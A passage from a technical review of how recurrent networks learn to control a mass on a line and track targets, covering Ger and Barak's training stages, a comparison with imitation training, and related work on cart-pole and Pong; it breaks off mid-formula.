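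where Re is the real part. For controller (a) the result is 0.0103 and 0.0306, close to the 0.01 and 0.03 in its formula. Ger and Barak recovered the gains from the eigenvectors of the reduced system, and the result matched the fitted gains closely as long as the third eigenvalue was small.

The following table gives values calculated from these formulas for six linear controllers, not measurements from trained networks. The cost is the expected average over 50 steps, with random starts like those in the experiment and an empty memory at the first step.

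| Controller | σ_zm | Memory product | σ_vu | Size of dominant pair | Third eigenvalue | k1, k2 | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pushes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1,147 |
| Position only | −0.04 | 0 | 0 | 1.020 | 0 | 0.040, 0 | 52 |
| Border of stability | −0.04 | 0.0202 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.020 | 0.020, 0.020 | 34 |
| Controller (a) | −0.04 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.990 | 0.031 | 0.010, 0.031 | 46 |
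| Fastest with one remembered reading | −0.333 | 0.296 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.111, 0.667 | 1.6 |
| Controller (b) | −3 | 8 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 1, 2 | 0.75 |

### Stage 1: pushing against the position

The loss falls quickly at first, as the network learns to push in the direction opposite to the position. Ger and Barak compare this policy to a proportional controller, which responds only to the current error. The recurrent weights hardly change during this stage, so Ger and Barak set them to zero in their analysis of it. The loss then depends only on σ_zm.

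The expected cost is far higher when σ_zm is slightly positive than when it is slightly negative. For a linear network, it is 1,147 at zero, 52 at −0.04, and about 49 million at +0.04, where the controller pushes the mass away from the target. At the start of training, σ_zm is random, typically about 0.1 in size, and can have either sign. Ger and Barak started many networks from different overlaps, and all reached a small negative value by the end of the stage.

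The best value stays small because a stronger pull, although it keeps the swings short by turning the mass around sooner, also makes them grow faster. At σ_zm = −0.1, the cost is back up to 214. With longer episodes the growth matters more, so the best value moves towards zero, roughly in inverse proportion to the episode length.

The policy looked adequate within the 50 steps of an episode, but when Ger and Barak let the mass move for longer, it swung ever farther from the target. The dominant eigenvalues of P had become a complex pair with an absolute value above 1. At this stage, the effective gain had a position part but almost no velocity part.

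### Stage 2: the plateau

The loss now plateaus while the recurrent weights change. The plateau ends when the dominant pair of eigenvalues enters the *unit disk*, the set of complex numbers with absolute value below 1. At the same moment, the network crosses from growing oscillation into the stable triangle in the plane of gains. The mass still swings many times before it settles, but each swing is smaller than the last.

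The cubic shows how much memory this requires. For small weights and σ_vu near zero,

|λ1|² ≈ 1 + |σ_zm| − 2 × memory product,

so the memory product has to exceed about half the size of σ_zm. At σ_zm = −0.04 the exact threshold is 0.0202.

The table also suggests why the loss hardly changes in the meantime. Raising the memory product from zero to the threshold lowers the cost from 52 to 34, still far above the 1.6 that a fast controller with the same kind of memory reaches. Raising it further to 0.03, as in controller (a), increases the cost again over 50 steps, because the positive weight on the previous reading cancels more of the pull towards zero and the mass travels farther before it turns back. The cost falls sharply only when the pull and the memory product grow together.

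#### Short-term control against long-term stability

Ger and Barak attribute the plateau to a conflict between two objectives and build a simplified loss for each. The long-term loss, L∞, approximates the squared magnitude of the dominant eigenvalue. Minimizing this loss makes the coupled system stable, but the loss does not measure how far the mass travels early in the episode.

The short-term loss, L0, is the expected squared distance from the target at step 3, up to a constant factor. Writing a for σ_zm and b for the memory product,

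L0 = (a + 1)² + (a + 3)² + (b + 2a)² + (b + 3a + 1)²

The four terms are the squared effects of the starting position and starting velocity on the position and velocity three steps later.

Near a = −0.04 and b = 0, the derivatives of the short-term and long-term losses have opposite signs for both a and b. The short-term loss falls if a becomes more negative or b decreases, while the long-term loss falls if a moves towards zero or b increases. Without any memory, the short-term loss is lowest at a = −0.47, a pull more than ten times as strong as the one that works best over 50 steps.

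The two losses both come from the network's single training loss, which is an average over 50 steps. Different weights minimise the early and late terms of this average. The late terms grow roughly as powers of |λ1|², so they dominate when the system is unstable and the episode is long.

Ger and Barak first expected L∞ alone to explain the plateau. When they applied gradient descent to it, the dominant eigenvalue moved straight down in the complex plane, whereas in the trained network it spiralled inwards. With L0 alone, it moved up along the imaginary axis, away from stability. A mixture reproduced the observed path:

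L_eff = α L∞ᵀ + (1 − α) L0, with α between 0 and 1

The exponent T is the episode length, and α sets the weight of the long-term part. Because α is a free parameter, the agreement is only moderate evidence for the explanation.

Ger and Barak's test with different episode lengths is stronger because it used full networks and changed the balance between early and late losses without changing the network or the mass. They started several networks from the same weights and varied only the length of the training episodes. Shorter episodes raised the dominant eigenvalue and longer ones lowered it, as the theory had predicted.

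#### The zig-zag path

The effective gain and the dominant eigenvalue both change unevenly during the plateau. σ_zm alternates between more and less negative values, and the training loss oscillates with it. When an update makes σ_zm more negative, the network controls the mass better early in the episode, but the mass diverges later. An update that makes σ_zm less negative has the opposite effect.

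Ger and Barak attribute the zig-zag to the conflict between the two objectives. In their appendix, they add that the curvature of the loss differs between the output weights and the recurrent weights. Such differences make gradient descent zig-zag in many problems that don't involve control.

The conflict explains why the good region is so narrow, but the visible jumps probably also depend on the learning rate. In the linear calculation, gradients near σ_zm = −0.04 are so large that clipping shortens almost all of them. Even so, an update of length 0.01, divided between z and m, can change σ_zm by about 0.014, more than a third of its value, so training can easily step over the best value and back again. A run with much smaller updates would separate the two effects.

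### Stage 3: faster control

Once the coupled system is stable, the loss drops again. The output weights grow, the dominant pair of eigenvalues moves farther inside the unit disk, and the mass reaches the target quickly and without oscillating. Ger and Barak argue that the output weights could not grow earlier because stronger pushes would have amplified the instability.

The third eigenvalue, which was small during the plateau, now grows and slows part of the response. This happens because the cubic's three roots always add up to 2 + σ_vu, so while σ_vu stays near zero, the third eigenvalue has to rise when the real parts of the other two fall. In the table, the fastest controller with σ_vu = 0 has all three eigenvalues at 2/3. To respond faster, a network needs a negative σ_vu, which means its memory changes sign from one step to the next, as in controller (b).

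A third slow component also makes the effective gain less exact, because position and velocity are no longer enough to describe the motion. Ger and Barak found that the two methods of computing the gain began to give different results at this stage. The fitted pair remained a good approximation because the third component stayed strongly correlated with the other two.

The conflict between early and late control continues inside the stable region. Ger and Barak divided the episode into an early and a late part and measured how the loss in each part changed from one training epoch to the next. When the loss improved in one part, it often got worse in the other.

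### Changes to the optimizer, the cost and the time scale

The stages could be a product of one training setup, so Ger and Barak varied several parts of it. They replaced plain gradient descent with Adam, an optimizer that uses running averages of past gradients to set the size and direction of each update. The oscillations disappeared and the network passed smoothly through stage 2. Plateaus could still occur, but they were usually shorter. The oscillations and much of the plateau's length therefore depend on the optimizer.

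In the main experiments, the loss did not penalize strong pushes. Ger and Barak then added a penalty on squared pushes and repeated the training with β set to 0.1 and to 1. The final loss was higher and the mass oscillated more before settling, as expected with weaker pushes. The plateau remained, the effective gain still ended in the stable region, and W again developed one dominant eigenvalue.

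They also trained a network that approximates continuous time, with steps of 0.1 and units with a time constant of 1. The same three stages appeared. The units respond with a delay, so the push arrives late, which again makes the swings grow under a rule that uses only position.

These variations all keep the double integrator and use exact gradients. They show that the order of the stages does not depend on plain gradient descent, free pushes or whole time steps. The loss also fell in steps in the tracking task, which has several hidden frequencies and is discussed in the next section.

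### Is it a representation of velocity?

Ger and Barak report no velocity probe in the main text or the appendices, so the case that the network represents velocity rests on the argument from stability. This argument is sound for the linear network, and it also holds for the tanh network near the target, where the units are almost linear.

The argument establishes that the network uses an estimate of velocity, not just that it carries the trace of velocity that exists even before training. The memory product is how strongly the network stores a reading multiplied by how strongly the output uses it. Because stability depends on this product, we cannot tell from the eigenvalues of P whether stage 2 strengthens the stored velocity, the output's use of it, or both.

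Training changed the recurrent matrices from random ones to ones with a dominant eigenvalue, so it altered the memory itself. Ger and Barak go further and write that the plateau "resolves only when changes in W support an internal representation" of hidden variables. That describes what happened in their runs, but a stable controller does not require changes in W, since the earlier calculation produced one with frozen random recurrent weights by changing only the output weights. Training the same network with W frozen would show whether the loss then stays on the plateau, leaves it later, or leaves it just as soon.

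The effective gain is hard to estimate under a very good controller, because velocity soon becomes a fixed multiple of position and many different pairs (k1, k2) then fit the recorded pushes equally well. The problem is small during the plateau, when the mass swings and the ratio of velocity to position keeps changing. In stage 3, the fit needs the same random disturbances of the mass that a velocity probe needs.

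Ger and Barak call stage 2 "building a world model". If a world model has to include how pushes change the velocity, the evidence does not show that the network builds one, since controller (a) is stable without any such model. Blanking the input or pushing the mass unexpectedly would show whether the trained network has one.

*Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* reports experiments of this kind on other agents, which settled into a repeating cycle of movement and network activity after they had found a solution. After a disturbance to either the physical state or the network state, the activity left the cycle briefly and then returned. This supports treating agent and environment as one system even when neither is linear. However, the disturbances came after training, so they do not show when the stability developed.

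### The role of small initial weights

The stages are easy to see because the network's initial memory is weak. With g = 0.1, the weight on the previous reading, zᵀWm, typically starts with a magnitude of about 0.01. With g = 1, it would start at about 0.1, larger than the best position weight in stage 1, and readings from many steps back would also matter. The network would then not start with a position-only policy, so there would be no clean transition from position to velocity, even if it ended up with the same controller.

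Even at g = 0.1, the initial value of zᵀWm varies between networks. In about one network in six, it is above +0.01, which is enough to stabilize a pull of −0.02, so these networks should need little change in W to leave the plateau. If this account is right, the length of the plateau should depend on the initial value of zᵀWm, which is easy to compute before training.

Small weights can also cause a plateau by themselves. In a rank-one network, the memory product has two factors, and the gradient for each is proportional to the other, so both grow slowly at first if they start near zero. The full network is less affected because its gradient for W depends on z and m, which start with a length of about 1. A change in W of size 0.02 in the right direction is also enough to reach the border of stability. Small weights therefore probably don't explain the plateau in the full network, and the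 conflict between early and late control is a more likely explanation.

Ger and Barak's follow-up of 2026 adds a complication. In the first paper, they had used gradient descent directly on the four overlaps as a stand-in for training the weights, while warning that the two need not agree. They now calculate the difference. In a linear rank-one network, the overlaps change according to

dσ/dτ = −G ∇L,

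where τ is training time, ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the four overlaps, and G is a 4 × 4 matrix. G arises because the overlaps share weight vectors. A change in z, for example, affects both σ_zm and σ_zu.

The entries of G also depend on six other quantities: the overlap of m with **u**, the overlap of z with **v**, and the squared lengths of the four vectors. Ger and Barak call these quantities *loss-invisible* because they don't affect what the network currently does. Together with the four visible overlaps, they fully determine the course of learning.

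To demonstrate the effect, Ger and Barak built two networks with the same visible overlaps but different invisible ones. The networks produced identical outputs, even when noise disturbed the input. When they then trained both networks to reproduce a filter, only one went through a pronounced plateau.

The formula for G assumes only that the loss depends on the four visible overlaps. This is also true in the simplified control task, so the same reasoning applies there when m is trained along with the other weights, even though the filter task has no feedback from output to input. A plateau alone is therefore not a reliable sign that a network faces a conflict between short-term and long-term control. The results of the test with different episode lengths are harder to explain by invisible overlaps, because all the networks started from the same weights.

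### A built-in velocity estimate, and noise inside the network

*Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) studies learning in a controller that does not have to discover velocity. PID controllers combine the current error, its sum over time and its rate of change. The paper builds this combination into a small recurrent network and trains three weights to minimize the loss on individual steps. Gradient descent reaches the best gains for that loss from every starting point.

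The guarantee does not cover long episodes, in which the controller's own actions determine the states it encounters. For the mass on a line, the next position does not depend on the current push, so the push that minimizes the squared distance after one step is −velocity. This push stops the mass where it is and never brings it back to zero. The best short-term action can therefore fail as a long-term policy, even when velocity is available.

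Ger and Barak's network also has no noise in its units, unlike the brain circuits such networks are meant to model. *A Theory of Noisy Linear Recurrent Neural Network Learning Dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) studies how noise affects learning in linear networks with small initial weights. The networks learn to add up an input signal, with older inputs gradually counting for less. Without noise, this learning has two phases, which Bordelon and colleagues had analysed in a similar task. First, the weights align along one direction. Then an eigenvalue of the recurrent matrix moves away from the rest until the network has the memory the task requires.

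Noise makes the input and output weights grow more slowly in the noisier directions of the network state. If the leak rate of the units and the target's decay rate are both 1, for example, the growth rate falls from 0.5 in a noiseless direction to about 0.21 in a direction with noise variance 2. The weights therefore align with the least noisy direction. If the noise is strong enough and a penalty limits the size of the weights, the best solution is to learn nothing.

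Vastola and Rajan trained on a fixed target signal, so their results do not apply directly to a network that moves a mass. But they suggest where such a network would store its velocity estimate if its units were noisy. Without noise, many directions work equally well, and the initial weights largely determine which ones the network uses. Noise would favour the directions in which a difference between two successive positions is easiest to detect.

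## What changes with imitation training and with other hidden variables

In closed-loop training, the mass swings out of control if the network doesn't use velocity, and the loss rises. An imitation loss doesn't include this penalty. Ger and Barak therefore trained a second network by imitation to see whether it would learn the same controller in the same way.

### A twin that learns by copying

The twin has the same 100 tanh units as the closed-loop network and starts from the same weights. It learns only to reproduce a trained teacher's responses to white noise (independent random numbers), so its training never involves moving a mass. To follow its progress, Ger and Barak also measured how well it controlled the mass, but they did not use this second loss to train it.

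The imitation loss fell by only about one order of magnitude over all of training. The control loss improved at first, much as in the closed-loop network, then rose to a sharp peak before falling by about four orders of magnitude. During this recovery, the imitation loss improved only slightly.

In the plane of effective gains, the two networks start and finish in similar regions but take different routes. They separate early, when the closed-loop network enters its plateau. The loss peak also appeared when Ger and Barak repeated the comparison with continuous-time networks.

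Ger and Barak also switched closed-loop networks to imitation training at several points in the third stage, when the networks already controlled the mass stably. The networks' gains again moved away from the closed-loop path, so an unstable start is not the only reason for the different routes.

### Why a close copy can be a poor controller

In a linear network, the push is a weighted sum of the present and past readings. Call the student's weight on the reading from k steps ago f(k) and the teacher's f*(k). If the readings are white noise with variance 1, the expected imitation loss over a long sequence is

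Σ [f(k) − f*(k)]²

The readings are independent, so errors in different weights neither cancel nor reinforce each other, and an error of a given size does the same harm at every delay. In the control task, successive positions are similar and every wrong push alters the later readings, so the same error can be harmless in one weight but disastrous in another.

A calculation shows how far the two measures can drift apart. Take a teacher with one memory variable s:

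u(t) = −0.75 y(t) + s(t)

s(t+1) = y(t) − 0.5 s(t)

It weights the readings by −0.75, 1, −0.5, 0.25, −0.125 and so on. The three eigenvalues that matter in the coupled system are all 0.5, so the mass settles quickly. Suppose a student copies these weights exactly, one at a time, starting with the most recent reading.

| Weights copied | Imitation loss left | Spectral radius with the mass |
|---|---|---|
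| 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 70% | 1.32 |
| 2 | 18% | 1.24 |
| 3 | 4.4% | 1.04 |
| 4 | 1.1% | 1 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.90 |
| all | 0% | 0.5 |

When the student has copied one weight, its imitation loss is down by almost a third, but the swings of the mass grow about a millionfold in 50 steps. When it has copied three, the loss is down by 96 per cent, but the swings still grow. The first four weights add up to zero, so a student that has copied only those does not push a mass that is resting in the wrong place. Copying the fifth weight makes the loop stable, although it removes less than 1 per cent of the original imitation loss.

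The example also suggests why the twin improves at first. A student's first weight passes through −0.04 on its way from 0 to −0.75, and −0.04 is roughly the best value for a position-only controller over 50 steps. The closed-loop network's weight stops near that value, but the student's continues because the imitation loss keeps falling as the weight approaches −0.75.

Ger and Barak's own explanation is that instability in the closed-loop network limits the growth of the output weights z until the memory supports a velocity estimate. Imitation imposes no such limit, so the output weights grow early and the student pushes hard before its memory can supply the velocity term. Ger and Barak present this explanation tentatively in their analysis and without reservation in their discussion, but they report no experiment that limits the growth of z in the twin. A real student also learns all the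 weights at once, so the order in which they develop is less clear-cut than the table suggests.

### Which delays a network learns first

Theory gives some support for the order in the table. *Learning dynamics in linear recurrent neural networks* (Proca, Dominé and colleagues, 2025) analyses networks that receive a sequence of inputs and produce one output at the end. It assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and that the weights already line up with the directions that matter in the task. Under these assumptions, the network splits into independent parts called modes. Each mode has an input strength a, a recurrent strength b and an output strength c, and it weights an input from k steps before the end by c·bᵏ·a.

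The product of a and c sets the overall scale of these weights, and b sets how they change with the age of the input. In the gradient for b, the error at delay k is multiplied by k·bᵏ⁻¹. With b = 0.1, this factor is 1 for a delay of one step, 0.2 for two steps and 0.03 for three. A network with little memory therefore learns mostly from recent inputs, and older ones gain influence only as b grows. The strength of the correlations also matters, and Proca and colleagues conclude that networks learn strong correlations and late inputs first. The weight on the current reading does not depend on b, so a student's pull towards the target can grow while its memory is still weak.

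Sometimes the memory does not develop at all. Multiplying out the squared error gives a term proportional to

c²a² (1 + b² + b⁴ + …)

with one power of b² for each step of the sequence. This term works like a penalty on large weights, especially when b is large. For targets that a mode could fit well, the gain in accuracy outweighs the penalty. For others it can be cheaper to keep b near zero. Proca and colleagues tested this with a target that depended only on the first and the last input. When the first input had little weight, the networks ignored it and used no memory. As they increased its weight, b jumped abruptly to a larger value. The teacher in the table poses a similar problem. From the second weight on, each of its weights is −0.5 times the one before, but the first weight, −0.75, does not fit this series. A student would need at least two modes to copy it.

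Proca and colleagues also dropped their simplifying assumptions and trained networks to report the sum or mean of noisy inputs. The recurrent strengths still approached the predicted value of 1. Networks trained to sum four inputs could also sum 100, but networks trained to average four could not correctly average 100, because their output weights contained the factor 1/4. A perfect fit to short sequences therefore does not guarantee correct behaviour on longer ones.

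### Which eigenvalues leave the bulk

The eigenvalues of a large random matrix fill a disc around zero, called the *bulk*. During training, a few of them can leave this disc while the rest hardly move. In *Dynamics of learning to integrate in linear recurrent neural networks*, Bordelon, Cotler and colleagues (2025) worked out how this happens when a network learns to imitate a simple filter applied to white noise.

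Their first target is a leaky integrator, which adds up its inputs while older ones fade at a rate c. All the weights start small, on a scale σ₀ that also sets the radius of the bulk. At first the input and output weights grow towards a common direction, and the recurrent weights strengthen along it. A single real eigenvalue then leaves the bulk and moves towards 1 − c. (In this continuous-time network, the activity of each unit leaks away at rate 1, so an eigenvalue of 1 would give a memory that never fades.) In suitable units of training time, the eigenvalue leaves the bulk after approximately

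(1 + c)/2 × ln[1 + 4(1 + c)/σ₀]

For c = 0.2, this is 1.9 units if σ₀ is 0.2 and 3.3 units if σ₀ is 0.02. Larger initial weights therefore speed up learning, but only logarithmically.

Most of the improvement comes late. In a simplified version, Bordelon and colleagues fix the input and output weights and let the target's fading rate approach zero. The eigenvalue must then grow from near 0 to 1, and according to their solution it takes 87.5 per cent of the time to get halfway. The long wait followed by a sudden improvement resembles Ger and Barak's plateau, although this network does not control anything.

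A target that oscillates as it fades requires a pair of complex eigenvalues. In simulations with very small initial weights, Bordelon and colleagues saw one eigenvalue and then another leave the bulk along the negative real axis. The two collided, left the axis and moved to their targets as a complex pair. With larger initial weights, the pair took a different path. The theory does not yet cover how these eigenvalues leave the bulk, so the detailed analysis starts with both already outside it. When the network had to learn three fading rates, the eigenvalues collided and separated repeatedly, which Bordelon and colleagues observed but could not explain.

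The recurrent weights do not always have to change this much. If the target eigenvalues already lie inside the bulk, a very large network can learn the filter while W stays almost constant, which is called *lazy learning*. The oscillating target in the simulations has eigenvalues 0.9 ± i, at a distance of 1.35 from zero. The untrained network is stable only if the bulk's radius is below 1, so a network that starts out stable cannot learn this oscillation lazily.

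The task itself also does not force a few eigenvalues to stand out. Bordelon and colleagues show that a long enough chain of units, each passing its activity to the next, can match a leaky integrator as closely as desired. But gradient descent from small random weights tends to find the solution with a single outlying eigenvalue.

Ger and Barak repeated the oscillating case with linear student networks trained to copy a teacher. A complex pair of eigenvalues again left the bulk and approached the teacher's, and students with an initial recurrent strength of 0.2 learned faster than those with 0.1 or 0. The student that started with no recurrence could still learn because its input and output weights started at their normal size. In the theory of Bordelon and colleagues, σ₀ scales those weights too, so the waiting time grows without limit as σ₀ approaches zero.

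All these eigenvalues belong to W alone, and those of the coupled system do not enter the open-loop loss.

### From copying to acting

Networks without recurrence can also fit their data well but control a system poorly. *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed* (Lippi, 2026) simulated a joint whose position x changed at each step to 1.05x + 0.15x³, plus a push and some noise. Lippi recorded 150 samples while a conventional controller moved the joint through small swings of 0.3. A feedforward network learned from these recordings to correct the controller, with a mean squared error of 0.0001. Lippi then stopped training the network, connected it to the control loop and set much larger swings as the target.

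The joint diverged in 64 of 100 runs. The other 36 had an average tracking error of 0.1218, compared with 0.2037 for the conventional controller alone. When the network kept learning during operation, the error fell to 0.0044. But a slow learning rate gave an average error of 0.7096, and a fast one without gradient clipping gave 19.31, both worse than having no network.

Lippi attributes the frozen network's failures to its own actions, which lead the joint into states missing from the training data. The experiment does not isolate this cause, because the larger swings would have produced unfamiliar states anyway. At a position of 0.3, the cubic term is only 0.004, too small to see in the noise, but at a position of 1 it is 0.15. Ger and Barak's twin isolates the cause better, since the control task stayed the same throughout.

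Neuroscientists face a related problem when they fit models to recorded brain activity and behaviour. Park, de Polavieja and colleagues (2026), in *Integrative neurocybernetic modeling in the era of large-scale neuroscience*, argue that such models fail when they have to act, because their actions lead to situations that the recordings don't cover. Training only in closed loop requires a lot of experience and can be unstable. They propose starting with recorded data, gradually adding episodes of closed-loop behaviour, and finally training on both objectives together.

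Park and colleagues propose this programme but report no experiment on it. Ger and Barak's results suggest testing the model regularly in closed loop during the first phase, to see when to switch to closed-loop training. A researcher who watched only the imitation loss would miss the peak in the control loss, and might switch just when the model was most unstable.

### Following a target with several frequencies

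Ger and Barak's second task has more hidden variables than a single velocity. A network moves a cursor in two dimensions to follow a moving target. Along each axis, the cursor behaves like the mass on a line, and the network's output is its acceleration. The target's horizontal position is the sum of two sinusoids, at 0.1 and 0.3 Hz, and its vertical position is the sum of two others, at 0.2 and 0.4 Hz. The phases are random in each 30-second episode.

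The network has 100 linear units and receives the two coordinates of the cursor and the two of the target at each step. Its input does not include either velocity, and does not directly show how the target's position divides between the two sinusoids on each axis. Its loss is the squared distance between cursor and target.

The missing information matters because the right acceleration depends on frequency. A sinusoid with angular frequency ω has an acceleration of −ω² times its current value. The factor ω² is about 0.39 at 0.1 Hz and 3.6 at 0.3 Hz, so two targets at the same horizontal position can require quite different accelerations.

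During closed-loop training, the loss fell in steps separated by plateaus. At each step the network learned another frequency, in order from lowest to highest. Ger and Barak confirmed this by testing the network on each frequency separately at several points in training. The eigenvalues of W also changed as the network learned new frequencies, as would be expected if it had to adjust its memory for each one.

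The order arises because a crude controller can follow slow movements before it can follow fast ones. Following the 0.4 Hz component takes 16 times the acceleration needed for the 0.1 Hz component, and the same delay causes a larger error at the higher frequency. The size of the errors does not explain the order. All four sinusoids have an amplitude of 2.31, so a cursor that stayed at the centre would incur the same average error from each.

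On the first plateau, the network temporarily got worse at 0.1 Hz while it was learning 0.2 Hz. Ger and Barak interpret this as a trade-off between keeping control of a familiar frequency and changing W to acquire a new one. The task design supports their interpretation. The two frequencies belong to different axes, and a horizontal push has no effect on vertical movement, so the conflict must arise within the network or its training. This does not prove that W is responsible, because the optimizer changes the input and output weights at the same time.

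Ger and Barak describe frequency as one of the hidden variables that the network comes to represent, but the tracking results could have a simpler explanation. A network could estimate the target's velocity and acceleration from its last few positions and add corrections for the cursor's own error. Such a network would need memory, but it would not have to represent any particular frequency. Testing the trained network on a new frequency, such as 0.25 Hz, would help distinguish the two explanations. A general estimator should track the new frequency about as well as the neighbouring training frequencies, while a network tuned to the four training frequencies should do worse.

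Imitation was harder here than on the line. With white noise as input, the students became unstable or failed to control the cursor. They learned only when the teacher controlled the cursor and they received the resulting positions. Even then, their control loss rose before it fell. They also had to learn their input weights, whereas closed-loop networks could learn with input weights fixed at random values.

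The imitating students' control loss rose at first and then fell more evenly across all four frequencies, instead of one frequency at a time. This is probably because the imitation loss compares pushes instead of positions. If the teacher follows all four components accurately, its pushes for the 0.4 Hz component are 16 times as large as those for the 0.1 Hz component, and their average square is 256 times as large. Slow movements therefore lose the advantage they have in closed-loop training.

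### Comparison with people

In 2025, Avraham and Mawase studied people doing the same kind of tracking task with the cursor's response mirror-reversed, so participants had to learn a new way of controlling it. Ger and Barak compared their network with summary data from that study. The measure of human learning was *orthogonal gain*, the part of the participants' movement that pointed in the direction required by the reversal. For each of the four lowest frequencies, Ger and Barak found the first practice block in which the average gain across participants exceeded 0.3, and divided that block's number by 20, the total number of blocks. For the network, they divided the point at which it acquired each frequency by the length of training.

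People and the network both took longer to learn higher frequencies, and the two curves were similar. Ger and Barak suggest that both are biased towards learning low frequencies first.

Fast movements are harder for almost any controller, especially one with delayed responses, so many learning mechanisms would produce the same order. Agreement is therefore more likely than it would be between two unrelated random orders of four items, which would match about 4 per cent of the time (1 in 24). The order is evidence against training by pure imitation, at least in this type of network, because the imitating students did not show it. It cannot show that people and networks form the same representation of velocity or frequency.

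The similar spacing of the curves adds little evidence. A different gain threshold could shift the human values, which can only change in steps of one block, or 0.05. Doubling the network's training time after it had acquired all four frequencies would halve all its values. The participants also began with a lifetime of practice moving their hands and had to overcome a familiar response, while the network started from random weights and did not have to learn a reversal.

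The network's temporary setback at 0.1 Hz would allow a more specific comparison with people. If people face the same trade-off, their tracking at the lowest frequency should get slightly worse while they learn the next one. The test would require individual learning curves, because people reach that point at different times and averaging over participants could hide the effect.

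## Evidence from other recurrent networks that must infer motion

Ger and Barak inferred the velocity representation from the stability of the coupled system. Other researchers have trained recurrent networks on tasks involving poles, video games and vanishing balls, and some examined the network state directly. Some of this work shows only that a task requires memory. The rest is relevant to the stronger claims described earlier, that a network contains a trace of velocity, uses an estimate of it, or has a model that updates the estimate when the readings stop.

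### Balancing a pole without velocity readings

The oldest of these tasks is balancing a pole on a moving cart, which the frozen-network study also used. The state consists of the cart's position, the pole's angle, and the velocity of each. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tested recurrent networks on a version that withholds both velocities. A harder version puts two poles of different lengths on the cart, so a single force has to balance both poles and three velocities are hidden.

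A controller without memory fails at these tasks because, without friction, the motion it produces obeys the same equations when time is reversed. Velocities enter those equations only as squares or products of two velocities, and a rule based on positions adds no other velocity terms. Suppose such a rule kept small disturbances small and made them all die out. Reversed in time, one of these motions would start as a tiny disturbance and grow, which contradicts the assumption, so at best the pole swings forever. The argument holds for linear and nonlinear rules and for any number of poles. It assumes that the controller reacts instantly, but a delay makes matters worse, as it did for the mass on a line.

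Brunato and Battiti (2015), in *A Telescopic Binary Learning Machine for Training Neural Networks*, compared networks with and without memory on the single pole. They trained the networks without gradients, by flipping single bits in the stored weights and keeping the changes that reduced the error. The pole was 1 metre long and started up to 0.4 radians (about 23 degrees) from upright. The network chose a new force every 0.1 seconds. Without any force, a small tilt can grow by more than half in that time, so controller (a)'s pushes would be too weak here.

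A feedforward network that received all four variables kept the pole up with only five hidden units, even when each weight could take just four values. Without the velocities, the best that Brunato and Battiti could obtain from a feedforward network was a slow failure, in which the swings grew and the cart moved away from the centre. A recurrent network kept the pole upright for 1,000 seconds, ten times as long as the simulations used in training. (The text gives this network 10 hidden units, a caption 20.)

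Training the recurrent networks often failed. Out of 30 runs for each size, none succeeded with 5 hidden units, 7 with 10, 13 with 20 and 4 with 40. Too little memory is unlikely to be the main reason, because by Luenberger's count a system with four state variables and two measurements needs only two memory variables. Three units are therefore enough near the upright position: two to hold the memory and one to compute the force. The search method and the limits on the weights probably account for many of the failures.

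The comparison shows that the controller needs memory, but not what the memory contains, because Brunato and Battiti did not analyse the network's activity. They describe the force as "quite jittery" and suggest that the discrete time steps may cause the jitter. It could also come from a strategy like that of the alternating controller described earlier, which does not estimate velocity.

*Deep Recurrent Q-Learning for Partially Observable MDPs* (Hausknecht and Stone, 2015) cites two other early studies that trained networks of LSTM units, which have gates that control what they store and forget. Bakker (2001) solved a partially observable cart-pole task with an LSTM network, which did better than comparable recurrent networks without LSTM units. Wierstra and colleagues (2007) trained LSTM networks with policy gradients on tasks with hidden variables. In most of the frozen-network study's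 cart-pole tests, random recurrent units did about as well as trained ones, so good balancing does not show that training created a representation in the recurrent weights.

### Playing Pong from single frames

Hausknecht and Stone studied the problem of hidden velocity in Atari video games. In Pong, the player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, and a single frame does not show the ball's velocity. The standard network for these games was the deep Q-network, which estimates the total future reward for each action, with later rewards counting less, and selects the action with the highest estimate. It had no recurrence but received the last four frames together, so it could infer velocities by comparing them.

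Hausknecht and Stone replaced one layer of this network with LSTM units and gave it only the current frame. The recurrent network did roughly as well as the original on nine standard games. It scored far higher on Frostbite (2,875 against 519) and far lower on Beam Rider (3,269 against 6,923), and the other differences were not statistically significant. Recurrent memory can therefore replace a stack of frames, even when the network has to learn from images.

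A flickering version of Pong, in which each frame had a 50 per cent chance of being blank, made memory more important. The recurrent network averaged 12.1 points on a scale from −21 to 21, while a network without recurrence averaged −9.9. The comparison network described for this game received the last ten frames, and the recurrent network also learned from stretches of ten frames. At least two of ten frames are visible 99 per cent of the time, so the comparison network nearly always had enough information to work out the ball's velocity. It presumably failed to learn how because the blank frames appeared in different places each time.

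Pong was an exception. In the flickering versions of the nine other games, the recurrent network was significantly worse than the non-recurrent one at Beam Rider and not significantly different at the rest. But when both networks trained on normal games and then played flickering ones, the recurrent network kept more of its original score at every level of flicker. A recurrent network trained on flickering Pong also played better as more frames became visible, and almost perfectly when it could see all of them.

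Hausknecht and Stone conclude that their network detects "relevant information such as velocity of on-screen objects". As evidence of what happens inside the network, they show the image sequences that most strongly activated three LSTM units. One unit responded when the player missed the ball, another when the ball bounced off a paddle, and the third when it bounced off a wall. Recognizing a bounce requires information from several frames, so these units integrate over time. But they did not fit a velocity probe, and a unit that responds to bounces might not vary with the ball's speed.

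The scores also don't show whether the network uses a velocity estimate, though they support the claim that it uses its memory. A player can return many balls by keeping the paddle level with the ball, without knowing the ball's velocity. In the flickering game, that player would still need to remember where the ball last appeared. The experiments included neither a network without recurrence that received a single frame nor one that remembered positions but not velocities.

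Estimating velocity is also easier in this task than in the double integrator, because the ball moves at constant velocity between bounces whatever the player does. The network can therefore estimate that velocity from two earlier positions without accounting for its own actions.

### Intercepting a ball that disappears

Rajalingham, Piccato and Jazayeri (2022), in *Recurrent neural networks with explicit representation of dynamic latent variables*, looked for velocity directly. In their version of Pong, a ball crosses the screen from left to right and may bounce once off the top or bottom wall. It is visible for about 1.2 seconds, then disappears behind a large rectangle for about 0.9 seconds. The player must place a paddle where the ball will cross the right edge. Twelve people, two monkeys and several hundred recurrent networks played the same 200 combinations of the ball's starting position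 and velocity.

Tracking the hidden ball is one way to solve the task, but it is not the only one. If there is no bounce, a ball at horizontal position x and height y, with velocity components a (horizontal) and b (vertical), will cross the right edge X at height

y + b(X − x)/a

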